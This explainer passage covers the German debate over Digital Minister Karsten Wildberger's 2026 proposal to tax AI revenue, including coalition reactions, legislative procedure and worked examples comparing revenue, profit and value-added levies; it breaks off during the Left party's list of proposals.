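# Reactions to German digital minister Karsten Wildberger's proposal to tax AI revenues

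## How are taxes decided in Germany, and why did AI become a tax question?

On 13 October 2026 the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel published an interview with Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister. Wildberger said that Germany must tax the very high revenues companies make with artificial intelligence, and that the money could finance change in the labour market. He softened the statement the same day. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out a day later, in *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer*, that Wildberger had not named a rate, tax base or timetable. The governing parties were still debating the idea in late November.

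Germans call the idea an AI tax (*KI-Steuer*), a loose label that covers charges on revenue, profit and value added. Those charges fall on different companies, and much of the argument depends on which one a speaker means.

### The coalition and its ministers

Three parties govern Germany together: the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), its Bavarian sister party the Christian Social Union (CSU), and the centre-left Social Democratic Party (SPD). The CDU and CSU form one centre-right group in parliament, known as the Union. When ministers cannot agree on a project, the party leaders settle it in a meeting called the coalition committee.

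Friedrich Merz, who leads the CDU, is chancellor. Lars Klingbeil, one of the SPD's two leaders, is finance minister and vice-chancellor. The economy minister, Katherina Reiche, and Wildberger both belong to the CDU. Wildberger joined the party in May 2025, the month he took office.

Wildberger came to politics from business. The German government's official biography, *Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, lists a doctorate in physics, two spells at the Boston Consulting Group, and management or board posts at Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone, the Australian telecoms company Telstra and the energy company E.ON. From 2021 to 2025 he ran Ceconomy, the company behind the electronics retailer MediaMarktSaturn. He is Germany's first federal digital minister, and his Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation is not responsible for tax. *#rp25 speaker Karsten Wildberger*, published by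 the digital conference re:publica, summed up the ministry's mission as making Germany "modern and efficient".

### How a federal tax becomes law

A federal tax normally starts in the finance ministry. Officials there write a draft and send it to the other ministries and to outside associations for comment. The finance minister then takes the draft to the cabinet, and it becomes a government bill once the cabinet adopts it.

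The Bundesrat, the chamber of the sixteen state (*Länder*) governments, may comment on the bill first. The Bundestag, the elected parliament, debates the bill in three readings, and its finance committee examines the details between the first and second. The Bundesrat then votes on the version the Bundestag has passed, and the federal president signs the law.

Parliament can handle a tax bill quickly. *Stand der Gesetzgebung Steuerrecht* (2025), from the tax advisers' association Deutscher Steuerberaterverband, lists the dates for the Tax Amendment Act 2025. The government's bill dates from 6 October 2025, and the Bundestag held its first reading two days later. The Bundesrat discussed the bill on 17 October, the finance committee heard experts on 10 November, and the Bundestag passed it on 4 December. The Bundesrat's final vote was scheduled for 19 December, less than eleven weeks after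 the date of the bill. This period excludes drafting and bargaining inside the government, which can take far longer.

The Bundesrat can veto many federal tax laws, because Article 105(3) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, requires its consent when any of the revenue goes to the Länder or the municipalities. It used this power on 8 May 2026 to reject a tax bill that contained a 1,000-euro relief bonus for employees. According to PwC's *Bundesrat approves amendments to real estate transfer tax legislation*, the governing parties then introduced a largely identical bill without the bonus in the Bundestag, which passed it on 11 June, and the Bundesrat approved it unanimously the next day. An AI tax would also need the Bundesrat's consent if some of its revenue went to the Länder. It might not if all the revenue went to the federal government, assuming the constitution permits such a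 tax at all.

A digital minister can therefore propose a tax, in an interview or in cabinet, and his ministry can comment on a draft. Officials working for Klingbeil, a minister from the other side of the coalition, write the draft. Members of the Bundestag may also introduce bills, as the governing parties did in June, but a minister needs the support of the parliamentary groups to use that route.

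### The dispute over Klingbeil's tax reform

When Wildberger gave his interview, the coalition had spent months arguing about a different tax. At the start of July, its leaders agreed on a package of 34 measures after about seven hours of talks. *Reformpaket mit Reichensteuer*, an opinion piece in the SPD's party newspaper, vorwärts, describes the compromise from the Social Democrats' side. They won a higher income tax rate for top earners, which they had wanted for years. They did not get a wealth tax or a higher inheritance tax, and they accepted fixed-term employment contracts of up to four years, double the previous limit, as a trial until the end of 2030.

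The core of the package was an income tax cut for low and middle incomes. The finance ministry (BMF) put the relief at about 10 billion euros a year. To help pay for it, the 45 percent rate would start at a taxable income of 250,000 euros, and a new 47 percent rate would start at 280,000 euros.

Turning the deal into a bill reopened the dispute. On 19 August, ntv's *Klingbeil legt neue Pläne für Einkommensteuerreform vor* (2026) reported that Klingbeil had revised his first version after heavy criticism from the Union and dropped several unpopular ideas. In *Income Tax Reform Act 2027*, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) complained that associations had three working days to comment, and that the promised 10 billion euros in relief had shrunk to a net 1.5 billion or so for 2027 and 5.6 billion for 2028. Some of that gap may come from how the relief is counted, since the ministry's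 summary gives the 10 billion first and then lists the tax rises that would offset part of it.

The sharpest exchange was between two ministers, Klingbeil and Reiche. On 1 September, Klingbeil attacked Reiche over the reform and spoke of an "opposition in the government", according to the dpa-AFX report *Steuerstreit* (2026). Reiche's ministry replied that it had approved the bill during consultations between the ministries, as *Wirtschaftsministerium* (2026) reported. The cabinet adopted the bill the next day without Klingbeil, whose government aircraft had broken down in the United States.

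Merz sent the bill to the Bundesrat on 4 September, and his covering letter, printed with the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes 2027* (2026), names the finance ministry as the department in charge. The Länder care about the bill because, by its own estimate, they and the municipalities would lose 995 million of the 1.55 billion euros in revenue that the government expects to give up for 2027, almost two thirds. The Bundestag scheduled the first reading for 8 October (Hausding, *Erste Lesung des Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes*, 2026). Wildberger's interview appeared five days later, so a CDU minister was talking about taxing companies more while his party's coalition partner was trying to get a contested tax bill through parliament.

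### Why AI raises a revenue problem

Germany finances pensions, health care, long-term care and unemployment insurance largely through social contributions, which employers and employees pay on wages. Cornelißen, who writes for the German AI website KIberblick, puts them at about 42 percent of gross wages in 2026, split roughly equally. Contributions stop rising above certain income ceilings.

For an employee who earns 4,000 euros a month before deductions, the social insurance funds receive about 1,680 euros. Half comes out of the employee's pay, and the employer pays the other 840 euros on top of it, so the job costs the company 4,840 euros. If the company replaces the employee with software, it saves that amount minus the price of the software, and the funds lose 1,680 euros. The company owes no comparable contributions on the software's work. Cornelißen concludes that the current system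 already rewards automation.

The state does not necessarily lose the whole amount. The company may earn more and pay tax on the extra profit, and so may the software's vendor, if its profit arises in Germany. But that tax goes into general budgets, not directly to the insurance funds, and it may not match the lost contributions. The loss also depends on what happens to the employee. Someone who finds a similar job next month pays contributions again, and the funds lose very little. The more serious worry is that many people will stay out of work for a long time or move to jobs that pay much less. That worry is behind the question Kipper (2026) put to several experts in *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer*: where will the money for social insurance come from if algorithms take over more and more work?

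Germany has more at stake here than most rich countries because it charges labour so heavily. According to the DIHK, taxes and contributions take more than 49 percent of the total labour cost of a single average earner, compared with an average of around 35 percent in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Contributions of 42 percent of the gross wage come to about 35 percent of the employer's total cost (42 divided by 121). Most of the rest of the 49 percent is income tax on wages, which the state also loses when a job disappears.

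Klingbeil's income tax bill already addressed one part of the problem before Wildberger spoke. Municipalities levy a trade tax on business profits, and a company with sites in several municipalities divides its taxable profit among them according to the wages it pays in each. A data centre employs few people, so its host town gets little. Under the bill, from 2027, wages would count for one tenth of the split and electrical capacity for nine tenths for companies that only run data centres. Suppose such a company pays 90 percent of its wages at a head office in one city and 10 percent at its only data centre, in another town. The town with the data centre gets 10 percent of the tax base today and would get 91 percent under the bill. Cornelißen is right that this moves money between municipalities without raising more of it, but the government had accepted, in this one part of tax law, that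 wages no longer show where a computing business creates its value.

### What an AI tax could mean

Taken literally, Wildberger's remark about AI revenue described a revenue tax, which a company owes on its sales whether or not it makes a profit. A profit tax, such as German corporation tax, applies to what is left of sales after costs, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing.

A value-added levy (*Wertschöpfungsabgabe*) falls on a company's wages and profits. Its supporters want it to supplement the contributions that employers and employees now pay on wages alone. The SPD's parliamentary group had moved toward such a levy in a September paper. The levy has little to do with value-added tax, which customers pay as part of the purchase price.

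A special levy (*Sonderabgabe*) charges a defined group for a purpose tied to that group, and constitutional law distinguishes it from a tax. This distinction matters because Wildberger linked the money from his proposed tax to a purpose. Separately, the coalition had agreed in 2025 to examine a levy on large online platforms.

Three invented companies, each with sales of 100 million euros, show how far the results diverge. The rates are also invented, apart from the 42 percent. The calculations ignore the contribution ceilings and do not count the employer's share as a cost.

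| Company (million euros) | Wages | Profit | Revenue tax, 3% | Profit tax, 30% | Value-added levy, 5% | Social contributions, 42% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care provider | 70 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 29.4 |
| Established software firm | 20 | 40 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 8.4 |
| AI start-up making a loss | 30 | −20 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 12.6 |

The revenue tax costs all three companies the same, including the start-up, which does not have the money to pay it. Under the profit tax, the start-up owes nothing and the software firm owes the most. A flat-rate value-added levy on top of existing contributions would take more from the care provider than from the software firm, because wages are part of value added. The levy would help companies with many employees only if the contribution rate on wages fell in exchange, or if the levy's rate varied.

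Cornelißen proposes the second solution, an "automation levy" whose rate rises with the ratio of profit to staff costs. The exemption for small firms depends on sales or value added rather than headcount, because otherwise a law firm that used automation to shrink from 60 people to 20 would become exempt. The levy is based on a company's current staffing rather than the number of jobs it has cut. A charge on cuts would run out after a few years, once the smaller workforce had become normal, and would never apply to a start-up that had always had few employees. The levy's weak point is that companies can shift profits between countries more easily than salaries. Cornelißen would average profits over several years and measure them for whole corporate groups, which would make shifting harder but the levy more complicated to run.

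### Work, AI and the state of the evidence

The urgency of the tax question depends on whether AI is removing jobs in Germany, but the people who raised it in autumn 2026 mostly forecast what might happen rather than counting jobs already lost. In its September paper, the SPD group says that wage tax revenue can fall when machines take on more tasks. Cornelißen argues from what would follow if jobs were lost on a large scale. Wildberger expects AI to give the economy a strong push. In an interview reported on 1 December in the Rhein-Zeitung's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI* (2026), he also warned that AI could make it harder for young people to start their careers, and called this a task for a generation.

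The income tax bill reflects a different view of the labour market. Its stated aim is to increase the long-term supply of labour at a time of technological and demographic change, and it gives larger tax breaks for work on Sundays and public holidays. The government would have less reason to encourage extra work if it expected jobs to be scarce. Both views can be right, since a country may lack nurses and electricians while its graduates struggle to find a first office job. Wildberger's idea of retraining people for skilled trades and care work assumes something similar.

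## What did Wildberger propose, and what did he say afterwards?

Wildberger was responding to Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who had proposed taxing robots and AI. Gates wants to weaken the incentive to replace people with machines, whereas Wildberger argued that Germany needs money to help workers through the change. "We must tax the extremely high revenue with this technology," he told the Tagesspiegel, adding that the proceeds could finance the transition and that this was "also my approach". The news agency dts reported the interview on 13 October in *Digitalminister will KI-Umsätze besteuern*, published by Unternehmen-Heute.

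The two purposes conflict. Gates hopes his tax will lead companies to keep more of their staff, in which case it would raise little money. Wildberger wants companies to buy a lot of AI, and his tax would raise substantial money only if they do.

### The Tagesspiegel interview

Wildberger expects AI to change working life fundamentally. He said there will be more employment in the long run, "but in other jobs than today". Workers would need retraining and new occupations, he said, for example in the skilled trades or in care. The country would have to pay for this, which would require growth and openness to "other instruments".

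He was less sure about the years in between. In a separate dts story on the same interview, Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*, he said that companies growing with AI are currently adding jobs, but he would not vouch for that continuing. The tax money was meant for this period, when old jobs may disappear before enough people have qualified for new ones.

Wildberger also returned to his suggestion in March that an unconditional basic income could be part of the answer to AI's effects on work. He would no longer use the term, which he considered loaded, but still wanted to look closely at the concept. According to dts, he wanted to fund retraining and the restructuring of the labour market through growth and taxes on AI business. Wildberger said Chancellor Merz agreed that the money had to be there first and that this required growth, but he did not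 report Merz's view of the tax.

Wildberger also said that if growth and value are created in Germany, companies must pay taxes there too. When the Tagesspiegel asked whether he would stick to a digital tax if US President Donald Trump threatened punitive tariffs, he left that open. He said a fair global system was necessary, but he was more concerned with how Germany could generate growth and value from AI itself.

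### What he left open

Wildberger did not give a rate, tax base or timetable, and he did not say who would pay. "Revenue with this technology" can mean the sales of companies that sell AI, such as chatbot subscriptions, or the sales that any company makes with the help of AI, which might include a carmaker that uses it to design engines. The phrase "extremely high revenue" suggests he meant the large AI companies, and dts understood him to mean AI business. But his sentence does not distinguish between the two kinds of revenue, and separating them would be hard in practice.

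He also did not say whether the tax would apply only to foreign companies. Cornelißen objects that a tax on AI revenue would also hit European providers, including France's Mistral and Germany's Black Forest Labs. Wildberger had praised both in the same interview. A high revenue threshold could spare them while they remain small, but he did not mention one.

### How to read the remark

Taken literally, Wildberger's remarks mean that he wanted a new tax on AI revenue. He said "must", named revenue as the thing to tax, and had a use for the proceeds. He was also responding to a proposal for a new tax, and the word "also" in "also my approach" suggests he agreed with it. Reporters took his remarks literally. At 7:12 that morning, the broadcaster ntv published *Wildberger fordert Steuer auf KI-Umsätze* (2026), or "Wildberger demands tax on AI revenue". The financial news agency dpa-AFX reported,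 in *Wildberger will KI-Umsätze in Deutschland besteuern* (2026), that he was arguing for such a tax.

Wildberger may have said "revenue" when he meant profit, as people often do. That would be surprising, because he ran an electronics retailer for four years. Companies in that trade can have billions in sales and very little profit, so he knows how a tax on sales can hurt a business.

His remark about growth in Germany supports another reading, in which he wanted foreign companies to pay a fairer share. Germany can normally tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business in the country, such as an office. For example, a US company might sell AI subscriptions worth 100 million euros to German customers through an Irish subsidiary. If it has no office in Germany, it may owe no German corporation tax. Cornelißen sees this old problem of digital taxation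 in Wildberger's remark and thinks it is only marginally related to AI. The reply about a fair global system also fits this reading, as does the question about Trump, since the journalists evidently believed that Wildberger supported a digital tax.

Even if Wildberger only meant that Germany should get a fairer share, that goal would in practice push it towards a new tax. To apply its ordinary profit tax to the subscriptions in the example, Germany would have to change its tax agreements with other countries. A digital services tax avoids that by taxing revenue instead. At 3 percent, it would raise 3 million euros from the US company. Wildberger could therefore have meant both, with a revenue tax as the way to get a fairer share.

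Or he may not have meant either one precisely. He spoke of an "approach" rather than a plan, and said he was open to "other instruments" without naming any. On this reading, he wanted some of the gains from AI to pay for the damage it does to the labour market, and the tax was one way to do that. The missing details fit this reading best, since a minister with a worked-out tax would normally be able to say who pays it.

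Wildberger most likely endorsed the principle of taxing AI revenue before he had worked out a tax. "Must tax" is too strong for a loose aim, but the rest of the proposal has too little detail for a project his ministry had prepared.

### The retreat on the same day

At 16:11, about ten hours after its first story, dts reported that Wildberger did not want to introduce an AI tax for the time being. "I want growth through AI and am not talking about new taxes," he told the broadcasters RTL and ntv. According to the story, Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger setzt auf KI-Wachstum statt zusätzlicher KI-Steuer*, he said Germany should let the growth come first and needed no additional tax for that. He also said the government would discuss the right regulatory framework.

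This did not quite answer what he had said that morning, when he proposed a tax to pay for retraining, not to produce growth. He briefly addressed where that money would now come from, saying that strong growth would bring in more revenue and that Germany would need it. He left a later tax possible by adding, "and the other thing we'll discuss then".

Whether growth alone would bring in enough revenue depends on where the growth occurs. Suppose a German insurer replaces 200 employees, who each earn 50,000 euros a year, with software from a US vendor that costs 4 million euros a year. The employees cost the insurer about 12.1 million euros a year, including 10 million in gross wages and the employer's share of social contributions, so its profit rises by 8.1 million. At a profit tax rate of 30 percent, Germany collects 2.4 million euros more from the insurer. For as long as the employees are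 out of work, the social insurance funds lose 4.2 million euros a year in contributions, and the state loses the income tax on the wages.

The example weakens Wildberger's afternoon position, because the insurer's growth in profit does not cover the loss. It also weakens his morning position, because a 3 percent tax on the vendor's sales would raise 120,000 euros, or 600 euros a year for each person who lost a job, which would cover little of the cost of training an electrician. The tax would also apply to AI that replaces nobody, so there would be more money for each displaced worker, but AI sales would have to be very large before it paid for much. Most of the loss disappears only if the 200 people find other work at similar pay. This is a good argument for the retraining Wildberger wanted, however the government pays for it.

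RTL and ntv also asked whether the tech giants in particular should pay. "That's a discussion we can have," Wildberger said, but Germany first had to create more digital value of its own. He asked how the country could tax something without mastering the value creation behind it. Germany had missed out on too much of the value from platforms and payment systems, he said, and lacked jobs and tax revenue as a result.

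The argument is weak as a claim about what a state can do, because France introduced a tax on digital revenue in 2019 even though the largest platforms are American. The argument makes more sense as a point about bargaining power. If German companies depend on US models and have no good alternative, the vendors can pass the tax on to them through higher prices.

### "Enough taxes"

Wildberger was blunter at the Arbeitgebertag, the German employers' conference, where he said "We have enough taxes," according to Cornelißen, who cites the business newspaper Handelsblatt. He called the debate about his interview a "difficult shortening" (*schwierige Verkürzung*) of what he had said.

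His complaint is partly fair. The morning's headlines were about the tax, while much of the interview was about growth, and his remark about Merz shows that he already thought growth had to come first. Readers who saw only the headlines would have missed that. But his call for a tax did not result from the interview being shortened. The agency quoted the whole sentence, which doesn't make the tax conditional on growth or suggest that it was meant for the distant future.

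Wildberger's remark about "enough taxes" also went further than his statement to RTL and ntv that he was not talking about new taxes, which left open the possibility that he would want one later. If the country already has enough taxes, there is reason to oppose any new one unless another is reduced in exchange. His tone may have been sharper because he was speaking to employers, many of whom would have to pay more for AI under a revenue tax.

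### A long-term option

Six weeks later, Wildberger backed off a little. At an event held by the magazine Politico, he said that AI first had to come into use and produce additional growth, and that other models could be considered in the longer term, once that growth was there. The news agency dts described an AI tax as only a long-term option in its 24 November report on his comments, which Unternehmen-Heute published as *Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe*.

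Wildberger now named a different source of money than he had on the morning of 13 October. He said that revenue from existing taxes would help people move into other jobs and would deal with the problems in the labour market "at least in part". He did not say what would cover the rest. He now said "could" where he had earlier said "must", and he no longer singled out revenue from AI. He spoke of large digital companies' market power and profits, and called it a very legitimate question whether they contributed enough to society.

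His priorities hardly changed between October and November. In both months he wanted growth first, expected workers to need new qualifications, and thought Germany or Europe should build more of the technology itself. In the interview that the Rhein-Zeitung reported on 1 December, he still predicted a strong boost to growth. What large foreign companies should pay also remained an open question throughout, even on the day he said he was not talking about new taxes.

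At the Politico event, Wildberger gave his best argument for putting industry before tax. He said a successful European platform could contribute far more to the common good through the value it creates. The hypothetical software firm in the earlier table would bring in about 20 million euros a year in social contributions and profit tax if it were based in Germany. A 3 percent revenue tax on a foreign company with the same sales in Germany would bring in 3 million. But a government can collect the 3 million while it waits for a German competitor, which may take years to appear or never appear.

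Wildberger's condition that growth come first has a similar problem. The agency's account of the Politico event doesn't give a growth rate or year at which he would consider it met. Opponents of the tax can always say there hasn't been enough growth yet, while supporters can point to the revenue he had already called extremely high in October.

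## How did the governing parties, the finance ministry and the opposition respond?

Wildberger's party was split. Karin Prien, another CDU minister, supported taxing AI about two weeks after he had backed away from it, while Merz and Reiche opposed it. The SPD had called for something similar in early September, before Wildberger's interview, and Klingbeil wanted the proposals examined. In the opposition, the Left asked for a broader tax on digital business and the AfD rejected the idea.

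### Prien's case for a tax

Prien, the federal minister for education and family affairs and a deputy leader of the CDU, told the magazine Stern that if value is created mainly through AI, the state has to tax that too. "There is no other way," she said, adding that Germany needed new forms of taxation. The news agency dts reported her remarks on 29 October in Unternehmen-Heute's *Prien drängt auf Besteuerung von "Künstlicher Intelligenz"*.

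The news agency dts reported that Prien was pushing for an AI tax, which may overstate how deliberate her remarks were. Another agency, dpa-AFX, quoted her answer from its first word, "Of course", in *CDU-Vize Prien für KI-Besteuerung* (2026), so she was replying to a question and may not have planned to reopen the debate. Her answer was still firm, and dts did not report her saying the tax should wait for growth, as Wildberger had said by the afternoon of 13 October.

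Her reasons were mostly about young people. She said the returns must not go to only a very few people and growth had to be ecologically acceptable. She also said young people needed a chance to own a home, rents had to be affordable, and everyone had to be able to support a family. She wanted more discussion of what AI means for young people's careers.

A tax on AI would not obviously help anyone buy a flat, and dts did not report how Prien thought it would. Her argument is stronger when applied to social contributions. If AI reduced total wages in Germany by 5 percent while pensions and other benefits stayed the same, the contribution rate would have to rise from 42 to about 44.2 percent to bring in the same money. Someone earning 4,000 euros a month and their employer would together pay about 88 euros a month more, and people at the start of their careers would pay the higher rate for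 longest. Money from an AI tax could cover the gap instead.

Prien did not want the tax to become an excuse for avoiding other reforms. She said Germany must at the same time dare to cut back the welfare state, make government more efficient and put more money into opportunities for children and young people. In her example of falling wages, lower benefits would also close the gap. Her combination of higher revenue and lower spending may be easier to defend inside the CDU than a tax alone.

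Exactly what Prien would tax is unclear. She used the term value creation (*Wertschöpfung*), which suggests a value-added levy. But SecurityDog (2026), in *Ministerin Prien spricht sich für eine KI-Steuer aus, die Union ist uneins*, wrote on the discussion site NRDLY that she supported a tax on revenue made with AI. The AfD described her idea as a tax on company profits.

None of these exactly fits what Prien said. A value-added levy applies to a hospital as well as to a software company, but she spoke only of value that comes essentially from AI. Tax officials would need a test for that. An insurer that handles 80 percent of its claims with AI might pass the test in its claims department but not in sales. Prien probably meant the principle that companies should still contribute when they earn money with few employees, and had not chosen a tax.

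### Reiche, Merz and the CSU

Two sources describe Reiche's opposition differently. According to dts, she has so far ruled out such a tax. SecurityDog, summarising an overview by the public broadcaster's news programme tagesschau, *Debatte in der Koalition über Steuer auf Umsätze durch KI*, wrote that she wanted to introduce AI before taxing it. That would postpone the tax, which is close to what Wildberger himself said after his retreat. The two accounts can both be accurate if Reiche refuses a tax now but has not decided about a later one.

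The argument for waiting depends on how many AI projects are barely worth doing. Suppose a German manufacturer can buy an AI system for 100,000 euros a year, and the vendor passes on a 3 percent revenue tax in full, raising the price to 103,000 euros. The manufacturer will still buy the system if it saves 150,000 euros, but not if it saves only 102,000, in which case Germany loses both the productivity gain and the tax. Many German companies are still unsure whether AI pays for itself, so there may be a lot of projects with such small gains.

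Waiting is also risky because a tax takes time to pass. The coalition's income tax cut took three months to get from a political deal to a first reading, although everyone involved already knew how income tax works. An AI tax would need a new definition of what to tax and who pays. If the government starts that work only once AI is widely used, the money will come too late for many of the workers Wildberger worried about. The government could avoid this by designing the tax early and setting a later start date.

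Reiche had opposed a related tax on other grounds. In 2025, Wolfram Weimer, the minister of state for culture, proposed a 10 percent digital tax on large internet companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Reiche considered the discussion counterproductive during trade talks with the United States, according to heise online's *Digital tax push hit*. That objection would also apply to an AI revenue tax that mostly affected US vendors, but much less to a levy on the wages and profits of every company in Germany.

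Merz has been critical of taxing AI, according to dts, or "rather critical so far", according to SecurityDog. Neither quotes him or gives his reasons. The closest thing to a reason is Wildberger's report that Merz agreed growth had to come first, but that agreement did not cover the tax itself. Merz may object to the timing, to new taxes on business in general, or to a conflict with Washington.

His position matters more than Reiche's because he leads the cabinet and the CDU. Prien is one of his deputies in the party, but like Wildberger she is not responsible for tax law. By late October, the two CDU ministers who had spoken for a tax had little power to introduce one, while the two opponents could do a lot to stop it.

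The agency dts described Prien's remarks as part of a wider debate between two camps in the CDU and CSU over the Union's basic direction. That description does not show how many members of parliament in either camp want an AI tax. Both dts and SecurityDog name only CDU politicians in their accounts of the disagreement, so neither account shows where the CSU stands.

In spring 2026, Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper, reported that the CSU was blocking a related measure, a digital tax or levy, within the coalition, even though Weimer had been calling for one for months. The newspaper also reported that, in the Bundestag debate on the subject, the Union warned of the consequences for small and medium-sized digital companies.

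This worry is reasonable. A software company with 5 million euros in sales and 250,000 euros in profit would owe 150,000 euros under a 3 percent revenue tax, which is 60 percent of its profit. The usual remedy is a high threshold, so that only very large companies pay. The Union's warning is therefore a good argument against a badly designed revenue tax, but a weak one against a revenue tax limited to large companies or a tax on profits. The warning also can't be treated as the CSU's position on AI.

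### What the SPD proposed in September

The SPD's members of the Bundestag discussed the question at a closed meeting on 3 and 4 September. On 2 September, dts reported in *SPD will KI-Gewinne stärker besteuern* (2026) ("SPD wants to tax AI profits more heavily") that they planned far-reaching decisions on AI at work. The group then published a position paper, *Damit Fortschritt bei allen ankommt: gute Arbeit im KI-Zeitalter* (roughly, "So that progress reaches everyone: good work in the age of AI").

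The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's summary of the meeting, *Für zukunftsfeste Arbeit und ein krisenfestes Land* (2026), does not mention new taxes. In it, the parliamentary group told readers not to be afraid of AI and said it wanted to bring employees along through data protection, training and co-determination, the German system that gives employees' representatives a say in company decisions. Bärbel Bas, the SPD labour minister, gave the meeting her view of working life in 2035 and stressed that Germany must regain technological leadership. Matthias Miersch, who chairs the group, said people should be able to trust progress again because good work remains secure.

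Because automation can reduce wage tax revenue, the group wants Germany to finance its welfare state more broadly. It says all working people and "further sources of income and value creation" should gradually contribute more. Cornelißen, who quotes this short passage, points out that the group does not specify the instrument, the rate or the base.

The sentence combines several reforms, and some have nothing to do with AI. Most German civil servants and many self-employed people do not pay into the statutory pension scheme. Including them would bring in more contributions at first, but the scheme would later have to pay their pensions. Charging contributions on other kinds of income would affect, for example, an employee who also rents out a flat and today normally pays contributions only on the wage. Neither change would make it more expensive for a company to replace its staff with software.

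The phrase "sources of value creation" is the part that could become an AI tax, and it most naturally means a value-added levy. A government could also make value creation contribute more by raising corporation tax or taxing digital companies' sales, and transferring the proceeds to the social insurance funds.

The paper's biggest gap is whether the new money would come on top of existing contributions or replace some of them. The three invented companies from the earlier table can show the difference. A 5 percent levy on their wages and profits raises 7.5 million euros. The government could use 7.2 million of this to lower the contribution rate on wages by six percentage points. If the whole reduction goes to employers, and any later effects on profit are left out, the result looks like this:

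| Company (million euros) | Levy, 5% of wages and profit | Saving on contributions | Net change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care provider | 4.0 | 4.2 | −0.2 |
| Established software firm | 3.0 | 1.2 | +1.8 |
| AI start-up making a loss | 0.5 | 1.8 | −1.3 |

With the exchange, the software firm pays more and the other two pay less. Without it, all three pay more, and the care provider pays the most. An SPD member could support the paper expecting either outcome, and a business association could attack it assuming the worse one.

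The word *Gewinne* in the headlines can mean profits, which a state can tax, or gains more broadly. The agency dts used it for something the SPD wanted to tax. Two days later, dpa-AFX reported the SPD parliamentary group's package under the heading *SPD-Fraktion* (2026), described *KI-Gewinne* as something to distribute wisely and fairly, and wrote of productivity gains. If 100 employees can do a tenth more work with AI, their company can raise wages, shorten the working week, cut prices or keep the difference. A profit tax applies only to what the company keeps. As a party close to the unions, the SPD may prefer to share the gain through higher wages or shorter hours, and higher wages would also bring in more contributions.

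SecurityDog reports that the group also called for fair taxation of profits. Its position still differs from that of Wildberger, who wanted the money for the labour market rather than the whole welfare state, and that of Prien, who wanted to cut the welfare state back. All three could agree that AI companies should contribute more but disagree about how to spend the money.

The SPD could accept benefit cuts in exchange for a new source of money, but nobody in these accounts had offered such a deal on AI. The coalition's July package was a trade of that kind, though parts of it fell through when officials turned it into a bill.

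### How the SPD received Wildberger's idea

SecurityDog describes the SPD as more open to taxing AI than the Union. Its evidence is the September paper, which predates Wildberger's proposal and so doesn't show how the group judged it. Given the paper, the group is unlikely to oppose AI taxes altogether, but an SPD member who favours a value-added levy could still dislike a tax on revenue, which ignores how many people a company employs.

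The Surplus account discussed below names only one Social Democrat, Klingbeil, as responding to the autumn proposals. As finance minister, he has to consider whether a tax is workable, so his caution does not show what his party's members of parliament would accept.

In the first week of December, the SPD again addressed the power of technology companies. It published 111 theses by more than 100 party members, which it wants to develop into a new basic programme over the coming year. According to *So könnte die digitale soziale Marktwirtschaft aussehen* (Rudl, 2026), an article on the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, the members regard market concentration as inherent to digital capitalism. They call European laws such as the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest platforms, necessary repairs to the existing system, and want a fresh start in economic regulation for the age of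 AI.

The theses are part of an internal debate and do not bind SPD ministers, but they suggest why a tax may not satisfy the party. Competition policy tries to prevent very high profits by making it easier for rivals to enter a market, whereas a tax collects part of the profits after they have arisen. The two can work together, but if regulators break up a monopoly, its profits fall and a tax on them raises less. A party that relies on taxing AI profits to pay for pensions would therefore have a reason to be lenient with the companies that earn them.

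### What Klingbeil's examination commits him to

There is little evidence of the finance ministry's position. In *Debatte*, published in the economics magazine Surplus, Jirmann and Hauser (2026) argue for and against an AI tax. The introduction, dated 21 November, states that Klingbeil wants to have the proposals examined (*prüfen lassen*), but does not quote him or a spokesperson or say when he took this position. "The proposals" are presumably those of Wildberger and Prien, whom the introduction mentions just beforehand as supporters of a tax. It also lists Reiche and Merz as still opposed.

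In German politics, a promise to examine an idea is a weak commitment. It does not oblige the finance ministry to write a draft, meet a deadline, publish its findings or support the idea if it proves workable. An examination normally comes before the first official draft. Klingbeil could fulfil such a promise by having his officials spend a week on a note or a year on a study.

The coalition's dispute over taxing digital companies suggests that Wildberger's proposal could also stall. The governing parties agreed in 2025 to examine a platform levy, but in spring 2026 the CSU was still blocking any digital tax or levy. By promising only to examine the levy, the parties had been able to include it in their coalition agreement without settling their disagreement.

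A serious examination would also be awkward, because Wildberger and Prien gave so few details. Officials would first have to design the tax themselves, choosing whether to tax revenue, profit or value added and deciding which companies pay and who receives the money. Only then could they estimate how much it would raise and how companies would respond.

The likely yield matters to Klingbeil because his income tax reform would cost 1.55 billion euros for 2027. Germany would need taxable AI sales of almost 52 billion euros a year to cover that with a 3 percent revenue tax. Sales of 5 billion euros would bring in 150 million. Klingbeil could not sensibly budget for revenue from the tax before deciding what counts as AI revenue, since a broad definition might cover ten times as much as a narrow one.

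He also had political reasons to leave the question open. His income tax reform was still before parliament, and endorsing an AI tax could have united the Union against another SPD tax plan. Rejecting the idea would have contradicted the spirit of his parliamentary group's September paper. Having the proposals examined let the CDU's ministers keep arguing with each other. This is an inference from his situation, and he may simply have wanted to know whether the idea could work.

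The finance minister's response leaves more room for a tax than Reiche's. His officials would have to draft it, so a refusal from him would have made it very unlikely. But according to SecurityDog, the coalition had no concrete plans for the tax at the end of October.

### The Left and the Greens

On 15 October, two days after the interview, Donata Vogtschmidt, the Left's digital policy spokesperson in the Bundestag, complained that the wrangling over an AI tax showed that the government completely lacked vision for the technology. In *KI-Steuer*, a press release from Die Linke im Bundestag, she said action was urgently needed because of "the digital expropriation of Europe". She told the government to develop the AI tax as part of a digital tax and of platform regulation that she considered long overdue.

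Her group wants to tax revenue generated in Germany from:

- advertising, social media and search engines;
- trade in user data;
- online marketplaces and platforms that act as intermediaries;
- AI applications.

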